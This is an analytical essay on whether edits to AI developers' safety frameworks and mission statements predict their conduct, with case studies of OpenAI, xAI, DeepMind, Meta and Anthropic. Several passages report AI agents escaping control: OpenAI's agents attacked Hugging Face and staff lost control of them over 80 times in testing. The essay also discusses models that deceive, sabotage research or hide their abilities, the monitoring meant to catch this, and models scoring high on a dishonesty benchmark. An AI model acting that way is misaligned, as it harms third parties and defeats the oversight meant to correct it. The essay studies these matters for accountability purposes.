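The edit matters more for models that come close to the threshold. METR and Anthropic disagreed in 2026 about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold defined as a doubling of progress. Outsiders would find it even harder to challenge DeepMind's judgment, because its threshold has no number or fixed baseline. Forecasters should therefore assign a lower probability to DeepMind declaring this threshold crossed by a given date than they did under the old text, even if their view of the models hasn't changed.

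### Meta replaces a ban with a condition

Meta's edit looks like the clearest new permission of the four. Meta published its new framework, renamed the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, on 7 April 2026 and stated the change openly in the changelog.

The old rule was less absolute than its label, though. It barred Meta from releasing a model that provided significant uplift towards a catastrophe, but it also required Meta to implement mitigations that would bring the risk down to moderate. Meta could have argued that a model with good enough mitigations was no longer high-risk and could be released. On that reading, the new text permits nothing new and is stricter, because it requires strong evidence that the mitigations withstand attack. The old rule could also be read as keeping any model that rated high in testing inside the company, whatever Meta did to it afterwards, in which case the edit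 removed a barrier to release.

Whichever reading is right, Meta will probably have a chance to use the rule. A company has little reason to rewrite what happens to high-risk models if it doesn't expect to build any. Meta's competitors were also building models that reached similar levels. OpenAI's framework already allowed it to release High models with adequate safeguards, and a literal ban would have stopped Meta from doing the same. The two companies define "high" differently, so the comparison is rough, but Meta is still much more likely to use its permission than OpenAI is to use its clause about rivals.

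The stricter half of the edit may better predict how Meta will release such a model. People who download a model's weights can often train the safeguards out of it, so Meta would struggle to show that a downloadable model's mitigations are robust to attack. Meta can, however, keep filters running on a model it hosts itself. If it follows the text, it should offer its high-risk models only as a hosted service, which would be a significant change for a company known for letting people download its models. Releasing the weights of a model that Meta had rated high-risk before mitigations would be good evidence that the new evidence requirement has little effect.

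An outsider needs a model's rating from before the mitigations to establish that Meta has used the permission. A model released with a moderate rating could have been moderate from the start, in which case the old rule would have allowed its release too.

### xAI removes limits on its models

xAI's framework offers the best documented case of a release that older wording might have affected, but the release came first. Stelling and colleagues note that the draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded them. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

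This edit came too late to serve as a warning about Grok 4. It also doesn't prove that xAI broke a rule, since the company had labelled the February text a draft. But it is more suspicious than most deletions, because a model had just exceeded the thresholds. xAI may have decided that the thresholds were badly chosen, or it may have wanted to avoid a public standard that its own product failed. Outsiders can't tell which, because xAI published no explanation for the change.

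xAI's criterion for releasing a model used to be a dishonesty rate below one half on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its beliefs when pressured to lie. This threshold was very lenient, since a model that lied in 49 percent of cases would have passed. xAI also said it planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. In June 2026, it replaced these sentences with a promise to apply acceptance criteria to each risk, but gave no figure.

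The edit matters only for a model that lies at least half the time, which makes it easy to test. Anyone with access to a model that xAI has released since June can run the benchmark. A score of 50 percent or more would mean that xAI had used the new permission. A lower score would not be evidence either way, because the old rule allowed it too.

The new criterion could even be stricter in practice, because xAI might have set an internal limit of 20 percent, but outsiders can no longer check whether xAI meets its criterion. If California's law applies to xAI, a published limit of 50 percent would also have made a breach easy to prove. The new wording resembles that of the European Code of Practice, so lawyers may have written it with regulators in mind rather than any particular model.

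### When the text changes and the practice may not

Stelling and colleagues were assessing xAI and DeepMind when both companies made their edits, so they could compare each company's scores before and after. They found that xAI had removed a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards, leaving a statement that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. xAI had also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately to "we may notify". Zhu matches the original testing commitment to a different sentence in the revised framework, where only who does the testing changed, but also codes this as a weakening.

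At DeepMind, Stelling and colleagues found several losses of detail besides the research threshold:

- DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".
- It shortened a list of four sources of information for monitoring released models to "post-market monitoring".
- It merged two hacking thresholds, which had numerical benchmarks, into one without them.

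These changes lowered the companies' scores on the relevant criteria. But Stelling and colleagues warn that a company might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying its public documents, or do the opposite. Their method can't detect either, because it scores only the published frameworks. It also gives firm promises more credit than discretionary ones, so changing "will" to "may" lowers a score even if the company's practices stay the same.

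This warning applies to some edits more than others. DeepMind's three councils could have kept meeting every week after DeepMind deleted their names, so the deletion is only slight evidence that they stopped. The missing hacking benchmarks are stronger evidence, because staff need some definition of a threshold to decide whether a model has crossed it. They may have a precise internal definition, but in that case DeepMind chose to stop publishing it. The xAI thresholds are stronger evidence still, because an outside reader can name the model that exceeded them.

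Stelling and colleagues cite version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as an example of a weakening that the company explained publicly at length. Such an explanation can show why a company wanted more freedom. To learn whether the company used that freedom, a forecaster still needs records of what it did, such as test results, lists of outside testers or security audit dates.

### Does a stricter text lead to stricter conduct?

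By contrast, DeepMind's next revision, version 3.1 of April 2026, mostly strengthened its commitments. Zhu found that of the 16 existing commitments that changed materially, ten became stronger and six weaker, and DeepMind added 11 new ones. Weakenings were a minority in only three of the twelve revisions Zhu traced, including this one.

DeepMind's 358-word changelog clearly announced eight of the revision's ten strengthenings and none of its six weakenings, so someone who relied on it would have thought the revision even stricter than it was. These numbers are small, but the contrast is large enough that a forecaster should check the framework's text before treating a revision as good news.

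Nobody has shown that DeepMind behaved more cautiously as a result, and stricter conduct after April would not be enough to show it, because companies often write down what they already do. If DeepMind had been running a certain test for a year and then promised to run it, the promise would not have caused or predicted the tests that followed. Promises of something new are more useful as evidence, particularly if it is expensive and DeepMind had not done it for its previous model.

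A new duty should usually raise the forecast that a company will act by more than a new permission does. A company can leave a permission unused forever without breaking its word, but a duty to test every major model applies at each release. If the company has promised to publish the results, outsiders can see when a test is missing. A missing test may also bring a penalty under California's law. Companies therefore have some reason not to promise more than they intend to do.

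Zhu's published coding sheet lists the ten strengthened commitments individually, so a researcher could check whether DeepMind met each new standard for its last model before April 2026 and for its first model afterwards. Only the commitments that DeepMind failed to meet before and met afterwards would be evidence that its conduct became stricter when the text did.

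## Charters, missions and statements of principle

Unlike a promise to run a test, most sentences in charters and mission statements are untestable, meaning that no observable act would violate them. OpenAI's mission, for example, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and the company could defend a release, a delay or a defence contract as serving it.

An untestable statement doesn't rule out any action, so deleting it doesn't let the company do anything new. At most, the deletion shows that the company's priorities have changed, and it is hard to predict a company's actions from its priorities. A company could come to care less about safety and still run all its safety tests because the law or its customers require them.

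Some high-level texts contain promises that a company could visibly break. For example, Google's 2018 principles ruled out weapons, and OpenAI's Charter has one promise that nearly fits this description.

### What OpenAI promised in 2018

In its Charter, OpenAI accepted a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. It promised to minimise conflicts of interest, to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and to do the research needed to make AGI safe. It also argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence, so the Charter can justify both caution and speed.

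OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it is more specific, but it applies only if the rival gets close to AGI first. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If OpenAI gets there first, the promise never applies. OpenAI would clearly break it only if it admitted that a rival met every condition and kept competing anyway.

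The most useful sentence for a forecaster in OpenAI's 2018 Charter was its prediction that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". The next year, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2. In 2023 it published almost no technical detail about GPT-4, though by then it cited competition as well as safety.

### The mission in nine tax filings

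As a nonprofit, OpenAI has to describe its mission briefly in a yearly return to the IRS, the US tax authority. Willison (2026) extracted the wording for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. He points out that the wording has some legal weight, because the IRS can use it to judge whether an organisation should keep its tax exemption.

| Tax year | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and to share its plans openly |
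| 2018 and 2019 | Drops the sentence about sharing plans openly |
| 2020 | Shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 and 2023 | Adds "safely", so that the aim is AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | One sentence, on ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity |

The last edit to OpenAI's mission statement, which removed any reference to safety, drew the most attention. Every filing before 2024 had mentioned safe AI in some form, so this was a larger change than removing the word "safely" alone. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI had removed a word found in every earlier filing, but her own list of the wordings shows "safely" only in the filings for 2022 and 2023. The list also contains six wordings, which makes five changes rather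 than the six in the title.

OpenAI also dropped "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had been in every earlier version. That phrase is more directly related to the restructuring than "safely" is.

The earlier edits would have been poor warnings. OpenAI added the word "deploy" in the filing for 2021, but it had been selling access to its models since 2020. It dropped the sentence about openness from the filing for 2018, but it had already announced in the Charter that year that it would publish less.

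### The restructuring came first

The edit appears in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, but Altman signed that filing on 17 November 2025. By then OpenAI had completed the restructuring, which turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that can sell ordinary shares. According to Delaware News (2025), the state's Attorney General opened a review of the plan on 9 October 2024, after press reports about it, and the review ended on 28 October 2025. The edit therefore came nearly three weeks after the restructuring and 13 months after the plan became public. It counts as coincident under the one-month margin, but it gave no warning of the restructuring. Willison and Gioino did not write about the edit until February 2026.

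The new sentence was also much older than the plan, since OpenAI had used almost the same words in its 2018 Charter. They were in its articles of incorporation too, as Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* pointed out when it asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring. The letter cited that sentence and a clause ruling out "the private gain of any person" to argue that the nonprofit had to keep control. So a sentence that is too vague to test when it appears on a web page can still constrain a company if it is in a legal document and a public official can enforce it.

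### Promises about profit and control

OpenAI limited how much its investors could earn until its restructuring removed the limit. The terms of an earlier investment were a better sign of this change than any mission statement. Gioino reports that investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI restructured. A forecaster who knew those terms had a year's warning and could see the financial consequence for OpenAI of not restructuring.

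In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to release the business from the nonprofit's control, but the final deal kept that control in place, so a forecaster who relied on the first plan would have been wrong. The nonprofit owns 26 percent of the company, but through a special class of shares it still appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Gioino writes that the nonprofit gave up 74 percent of control, but that figure is the share of the company that others own.

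The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) made this and other promises enforceable in court. The status of each promise below comes mainly from Not For Private Gain's September 2026 audit.

| Promise | What would break it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors | A change in the share rights | Kept |
| A second director will sit only on the nonprofit's board within a year | A missed deadline | Kept, in September 2026 |
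| The company publishes the Charter | Taking it down | Kept |
| The company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | A missed deadline | No report by September 2026, but not yet due |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security matters | A safety decision made for profit | Disputed |

Outsiders can check the first four. The audit lists the second director as still missing. But the *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics a year after the deal, records that AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline.

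The last promise matters most and is the hardest to check. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" because of the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a test in June but advised that there was no need to stop it. That looks like poor judgement, but we can't tell whether profit influenced the advice without knowing why they gave it. There is also some evidence in OpenAI's favour. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, testified in May that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed.

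A later edit to the mission would be more informative than the one on the tax form. Before the company can change the mission in its certificate of incorporation, the nonprofit has to approve the change in writing and give California's Attorney General 21 days' notice. OpenAI would be unlikely to go through that just to tidy the wording. However, the agreement doesn't require the Attorney General to publish the notice, and the notice requirement doesn't cover changes to the OpenAI Charter.

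### Has OpenAI replaced the Charter?

OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter, but it now has a second set of principles. In April, Altman (2026) listed five in *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The list doesn't include the Charter's promise to stop and assist. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he didn't commit OpenAI to giving up a race.

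OpenAI seems to prefer the newer text. In its public policy agenda, it says the five principles guide its work. Not For Private Gain found the old promise still on the website in September but little sign of how OpenAI now regards it, and asked the company to confirm that the promise still applies.

Altman also promised that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". Outsiders can check this promise, unlike the principles themselves. The post that contains it does poorly on transparency, since it never mentions the Charter or explains why the earlier promise is missing.

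The omission should barely change a forecast of whether OpenAI would stop competing and assist a rival, because few people in early 2026 can have expected it to. The principles are more informative about what OpenAI had already done. Altman cited the principle of universal prosperity to explain why OpenAI was buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue was relatively small. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* describes the list as a justification of business decisions and a probable answer to criticism of the Pentagon deal two months before, which would make the principles a lagging edit.

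OpenAI restated its priorities again on 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Its stated "core belief" is that AI should maximise human empowerment and leave people in control, and it argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A specific limit would be testable. But when a company restates its beliefs twice in eight months, forecasters have less reason to read much into any one version.

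### The commitments Anthropic took off its website

In July 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies agreed to voluntary commitments proposed by the Biden administration. Anthropic listed them on its transparency hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices, until around the end of February 2025, about six weeks after Biden left office. The Midas Project noticed that some were missing. According to All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*, the missing commitments included pledges to share information about managing AI risks with industry and government, and to research bias and discrimination.

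Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that the company still intended to honour the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). His assurance does not explain the deletion, but it is consistent with it, because Anthropic deleted its own notice of promises it had made elsewhere, and removing the notice did not release the company from them.

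In July 2026, the hub included the substance of both pledges. Anthropic described its work with British and American government institutes on testing and reported doing research on discriminatory outputs. It linked these activities to the G7 code, the Seoul commitments and other pledges, but not to the Biden White House commitments. Anthropic may have restored this material or never fully removed it.

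The deletion apparently did not mean that Anthropic would stop this work, but the evidence is thin because it is the company's own description and contains no figures. Anthropic could have halved its research on bias and written the same sentence. Better tests would be a count of its published studies on discrimination in the two years before and after the deletion, and the scores that researchers have given companies on the White House commitments.

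### A change of purpose or a change of drafting?

Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from its mission, thinks the edit reveals a change of purpose. He argues in The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, and in comments quoted by Gioino, that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products. He also fears that nobody will be able to hold the boards accountable for safety if the mission doesn't mention it. This fear has some force, because a director who may consider only the mission could argue that releasing a risky but useful model quickly benefits humanity. Delaware's Attorney General has described the mission as including "safe development", which would help to answer such a director, although the mission itself doesn't contain those words.

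The other view is that the edit followed from legal drafting. OpenAI had just agreed with California that the mission in its certificate of incorporation would stay the same, so whoever prepared the tax form had good reason to copy that wording. The form still contains the phrase "safely benefits humanity" in its account of why OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee, which would be odd if the company were trying to remove the idea. When OpenAI announced the restructuring, it said its words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal".

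Drafting better explains the loss of "safely", but it doesn't fully explain the loss of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman signed the form under penalty of perjury, weeks after OpenAI had removed the limit on its investors' profits. The old phrase would have been awkward to sign, so the deletion reflected a real change that was already public knowledge.

Suppose a forecaster thought in November 2025 that there was a 30 percent chance that OpenAI had lowered the priority of safety. If the lawyers had an 80 percent chance of shortening the mission if OpenAI had lowered that priority, and a 70 percent chance if it hadn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.14, and the shortened mission raises the forecaster's probability to 33 percent.

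OpenAI's later conduct has not settled the matter. The *OpenAI Report Card* claims that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since removing safety from its mission, but the details it gives show that the closures happened over about two years. OpenAI closed two of the four teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, before the edit. As evidence the other way, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reported that Altman told the council in September that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable. But he spoke two months after the Hugging Face breach, when a company might have made the same speech whether or not safety was still a priority.

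Internal documents could show which view is right. The drafting explanation is right if the first draft of the new wording came from a tax preparer who copied the certificate, and Ebrahim is probably right if the board discussed whether safety still belonged in the mission. Without those documents, outsiders would need measures of conduct taken the same way before and after November 2025, such as the share of computing power that OpenAI gives to safety research or how often the Safety and Security Committee delays a model. Kolter's two delays can't be used this way yet, because OpenAI has not disclosed when they happened.

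## How often conduct departs from a policy that has not changed

A company can break a promise without changing its wording, and someone who follows only edits will miss it. How much this matters depends on how often companies depart from their published policies and how many of those departures follow an edit that could have served as a warning. For example, if nine in ten departures came without an earlier edit, someone with a complete record of edits would have had warning of only one in ten.

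Commitments to governments are a good place to start, because a developer can't edit them alone. When a developer departs from one, the text has nearly always stayed the same.

### What companies could show for their White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the sixteen companies that had signed the Biden administration's voluntary commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws in its systems. They then searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each question where they found enough evidence that it had kept its promise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations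 of company and question. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3 percent. Companies did worst on their promise to secure model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The study also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but that can't be right, because it would require 11 of the 48 available points, and the other five companies earned at most two each, or ten in total.

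A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, so it may reflect silence rather than a breach. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Companies also have a fair reason to keep security details private, since they could help a thief. OpenAI, for example, scored zero for a programme to detect insider threats. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on one of its coding models, lists insider-risk programmes among the company's protections. OpenAI may have had such a programme in 2024 without describing it, or it may have set one up later.

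The scoring was generous in other places. The average for watermarking and other ways of marking AI-generated content was 92 percent, largely because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some exploitation. Because a company could score zero on a commitment it kept and get the point for one it broke, the 47 percent of questions without evidence does not measure how often companies broke their commitments, and the true rate could be even higher.

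The differences between commitments are more informative than the average. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. A forecaster should therefore be most doubtful about promises that don't attract customers and that outsiders can't check.

### The Seoul deadline

Promises with deadlines are easier to check. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had until 10 February 2025 to publish a safety framework. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six companies an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

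The 62 percent figure (ten of sixteen) combines very different failures. Meta's framework was dated a week before the deadline, but the Midas Project considered it incomplete. According to Gallagher, xAI published a draft in February that was mostly placeholders, and a fuller version six months late. The grades are one advocacy group's judgement, but anyone can check whether a company had a framework on the deadline. The record is poor even on that easier test. By METR's count, at least eight of the twenty eventual signatories had no framework at the end of 2025.

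### Frameworks that gave way when a model was ready

Safety frameworks are a harder test for someone who tracks edits, because developers can change them whenever they like. In her 2026 account of the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher argues that when a commitment conflicts with shipping a model, companies seem to set the commitment aside. In some of her cases the company rewrote the rule, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, but in others it released the model without changing the text.

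The clearest of these cases involves xAI's former limit of 50 percent on a model's dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark. A week after publishing the limit in August 2025, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts as an agent, as coding models do. xAI deleted the limit in June 2026, so a forecaster who waited for the deletion before predicting such a release would have been about ten months late.

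xAI did not ignore the limit entirely, or so a later score suggests. Grok 4.1 Thinking came in at 49 percent, just within it. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but her comparison with the threshold makes sense only for a dishonesty rate.) One score so close to the line could also be chance.

Google's case is less clear. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released a version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first replied that the ones for Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later added that it had run further safety evaluations before the launch. A week after the launch it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, from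 which Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model since the launch. If so, people used an undisclosed model for seven days, but Google may still have kept its promise, because it could have evaluated the model without publishing the results.

AI companies publish model reports late, or not at all, often enough that another lapse is weak evidence about any one company. In spring 2025, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before it published a model card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Both companies had promised the White House in 2023 to report publicly on significant new models, but the word "significant" left them room to decide which models counted.

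Gallagher also quotes an explanation from Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original scaling policy. Karnofsky wrote that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But a company that did would change its assessment of the model, not its policy, so comparing versions of the policy would show no change.

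Gallagher's cases can't show how often companies depart from their policies, because the Midas Project looks for violations and she doesn't count the releases for which companies kept their word. Companies sometimes keep their word even when it puts them at a disadvantage. *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra, moved the model into isolated testing and committed to outside evaluation. Nobody could have predicted these steps from a policy edit either.

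### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024. A few days later, people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to the promised share.

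OpenAI appears to have broken this promise, but its wording meant that nobody could prove a breach for years. The promise set no yearly amounts, and the four years end in July 2027. OpenAI could also count alignment research by other teams. The promise gets easier to keep as OpenAI's computing power grows, because it covers only a fifth of what the company had in 2023. If the total has tripled every year since, that fifth was less than 1 percent of the total by July 2026.

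Watching the announcement for changes would not have helped a forecaster in 2023 predict whether OpenAI would keep this promise. The useful evidence was the team's actual allocation, which only insiders could see.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best documented dispute over an unchanged framework began on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability in hacking. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three relevant tests.

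Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as Fortune (2026) summarised it, OpenAI will not release a model rated High without first putting safeguards in place. OpenAI described many safeguards against misuse by customers, including automatic monitoring of conversations, account bans and identity checks. The dispute is about safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model itself deceives people, sabotages research or hides its abilities. That risk also arises when OpenAI's own staff use the model.

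The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards that its framework required, which would violate SB 53 as well as break OpenAI's own promise. OpenAI disputed the allegation, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's system card, in which the company acknowledged that it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact. It wrote that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it sets out whether its protections are good enough. In a note, the company said it had "recently realized" that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any model with High hacking ability needed these safeguards for internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that ability came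 "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. A spokesperson said the model had gone through the full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy, according to proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

Critics dispute both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic of the company, reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI can't show the model lacks autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. OpenAI concedes it has no robust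 test for long-range autonomy.

One passage in the system card makes OpenAI's position more awkward. US government testers found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours and 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). One would expect this from a model with long-range autonomy, or close to it, though it doesn't prove that the model could carry out a sabotage plan of its own, because people had set it the tasks.

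The critics have the better argument about what the framework says. OpenAI admits that a reader could take it to require the safeguards, and a company that writes its own rules should be held responsible for writing them badly. It is less certain that a court would find a violation, since OpenAI could argue that it followed a reasonable reading in good faith. OpenAI could have avoided the question by amending the framework before the release, which SB 53 allows. As Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, has said, the law requires little more than a voluntary plan and honesty about it.

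OpenAI instead changed the meaning of the rule through a note in a different document. The note narrowed the rule's scope as much as an edit would have, but comparing versions of the framework would not have revealed it. A forecaster who tracks a framework therefore has to read the system cards as well. The note also made a later edit predictable, because OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning explicit in future versions. If it does, that edit will come after the conduct it permits.

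The complaint has had no public official outcome. In February the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has since announced no finding about GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Missing risk tiers and the lawsuit against OpenAI

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of further violations. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, defines risk tiers for four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had committed to giving each new model a tier for each danger. OpenAI's reports on the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September included no tiers.

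OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations. That answer is fairly convincing for hacking, which OpenAI did assess under the Preparedness Framework, but weak for loss of control, for which the framework has no assessment, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, in which case the dispute would be about whether it had promised to publish them.

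ConductAtlas (2026), a text tracker, recorded a change to the framework's web page between 2 and 4 September, the week of Astra's release. OpenAI had removed a link to an article about the Hugging Face incident and added one to its safety overview of Astra. The tracker could not record that the reports on Astra lacked risk tiers.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* (Barmann, 2026) describes two claims, public nuisance and unfair competition. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of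 its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

No court has ruled on these allegations. The suit could still produce better evidence than any outside study, because the state can demand internal records. If OpenAI did breach internal policies, outsiders had no text of those policies, edited or not, to compare with its conduct.

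### How large is the blind spot?

We can roughly estimate how often developers depart from their policies from cases where a developer departed from its safety framework, or arguably would have under the older wording.

| Conduct | Nearest edit to the relevant text |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's four shortfalls under version 1.0 of its policy | Afterwards, in October 2024 |
| Anthropic activates ASL-3 without the ASL-4 evaluations that the old rule may have required | Less than two months before |
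| Anthropic releases Opus 4 under a narrower security standard | Eight days before |
| xAI releases Grok Code Fast 1 above its dishonesty limit | About ten months after |
| Google upgrades Deep Think without publishing new evaluations | None known |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards | None, only a note in the system card |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and Astra without published risk tiers | None known |

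In five of the seven cases, or 71 percent, the company had not edited its policy first. Seven cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 36 to 92 percent. They aren't random, and several are disputed. Watchdogs look for conduct that breaks the current policy, which makes departures without an edit more likely to enter the list. But these departures, such as a skipped internal test, are also the easiest for companies to hide, so the list probably misses many of them.

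It seems reasonable to assume that more than half of departures happen without an earlier edit to the policy, but a much more precise estimate doesn't seem justified. In the earlier example about outside tests, 60 percent of the companies that skip the test were assumed to leave their promise in place, and nothing in these cases justifies lowering that figure. SB 53 should lower it over time by giving companies a reason to edit their policies before departing from them. In the law's first year, however, OpenAI responded to two complaints by defending its conduct under the existing text.

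### Tracking what the models do

Researchers can also track models' behavior directly, which can reveal changes in practice that no document announced. Dai and colleagues do this with AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals using prompts drawn from more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages covering 421 topics. They found that refusals differ between companies and between models.

Such a system can detect that a company has loosened its model overall much more easily than that it has loosened it on a single topic, such as abortion. Suppose a model refuses 10 percent of prompts, and treat each page as an independent trial. With 3,000 pages, a change of about 1.5 percentage points between two rounds would be larger than chance would usually produce. But 3,000 pages spread over 421 topics leaves about seven per topic, and with seven pages the change would have to be about 31 points. Analyzing related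 topics together would help.

One also can't tell from a shift in refusals whether the company decided to allow a subject or altered the refusals by accident while retraining the model for some other purpose. The effect on customers is the same, but a forecaster would expect a deliberate change to last and an accidental one to disappear in the next version. Models can also avoid a question without openly refusing, by giving a vague or partial answer. Dai and colleagues list better detection of such answers as future work.

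Comparing texts and testing models reveal different things:

| Event | Does text comparison show it? | Does repeated testing show it? |
|---|---|---|
| A model starts answering questions it used to refuse, under the same policy | No | Yes |
| A company enforces a rule in English but not in Chinese | No | Yes |
| A company deletes a ban, but its model still refuses | Yes | No |
| A company drops a promise to pause at a future threshold | Yes | No |
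| A company releases a model without the promised outside test | No | No |
| A company gives one customer a less restricted model | No | No |

The last two rows need other evidence, such as the testers named in a system card or the terms of a contract. This is a serious limit of outside testing, because the most important promises in safety frameworks concern what companies do before a release, when outsiders have no model to test.

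Used together, the two methods can show whether a policy edit comes before or after the change in a model's behaviour. Suppose a company deletes its ban on a use such as drone targeting in May. The edit came after the change if the model began answering questions about drone targeting in March, and two months before it if the model refused them until July. AI Watchman can't yet be used to settle such cases, because it covers social issues. Someone would have to build a similar set of prompts about weapons, surveillance and hacking, and run it long enough before an edit to establish the model's normal behaviour.

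## What other fields found when they tested edited texts against behaviour

AI developers have revised their safety frameworks too rarely to show whether edits predict behaviour. Zhu found only nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Researchers in finance, climate policy, political science and privacy have compared far more public texts with what the organisations that published them did.

### Annual reports and share prices

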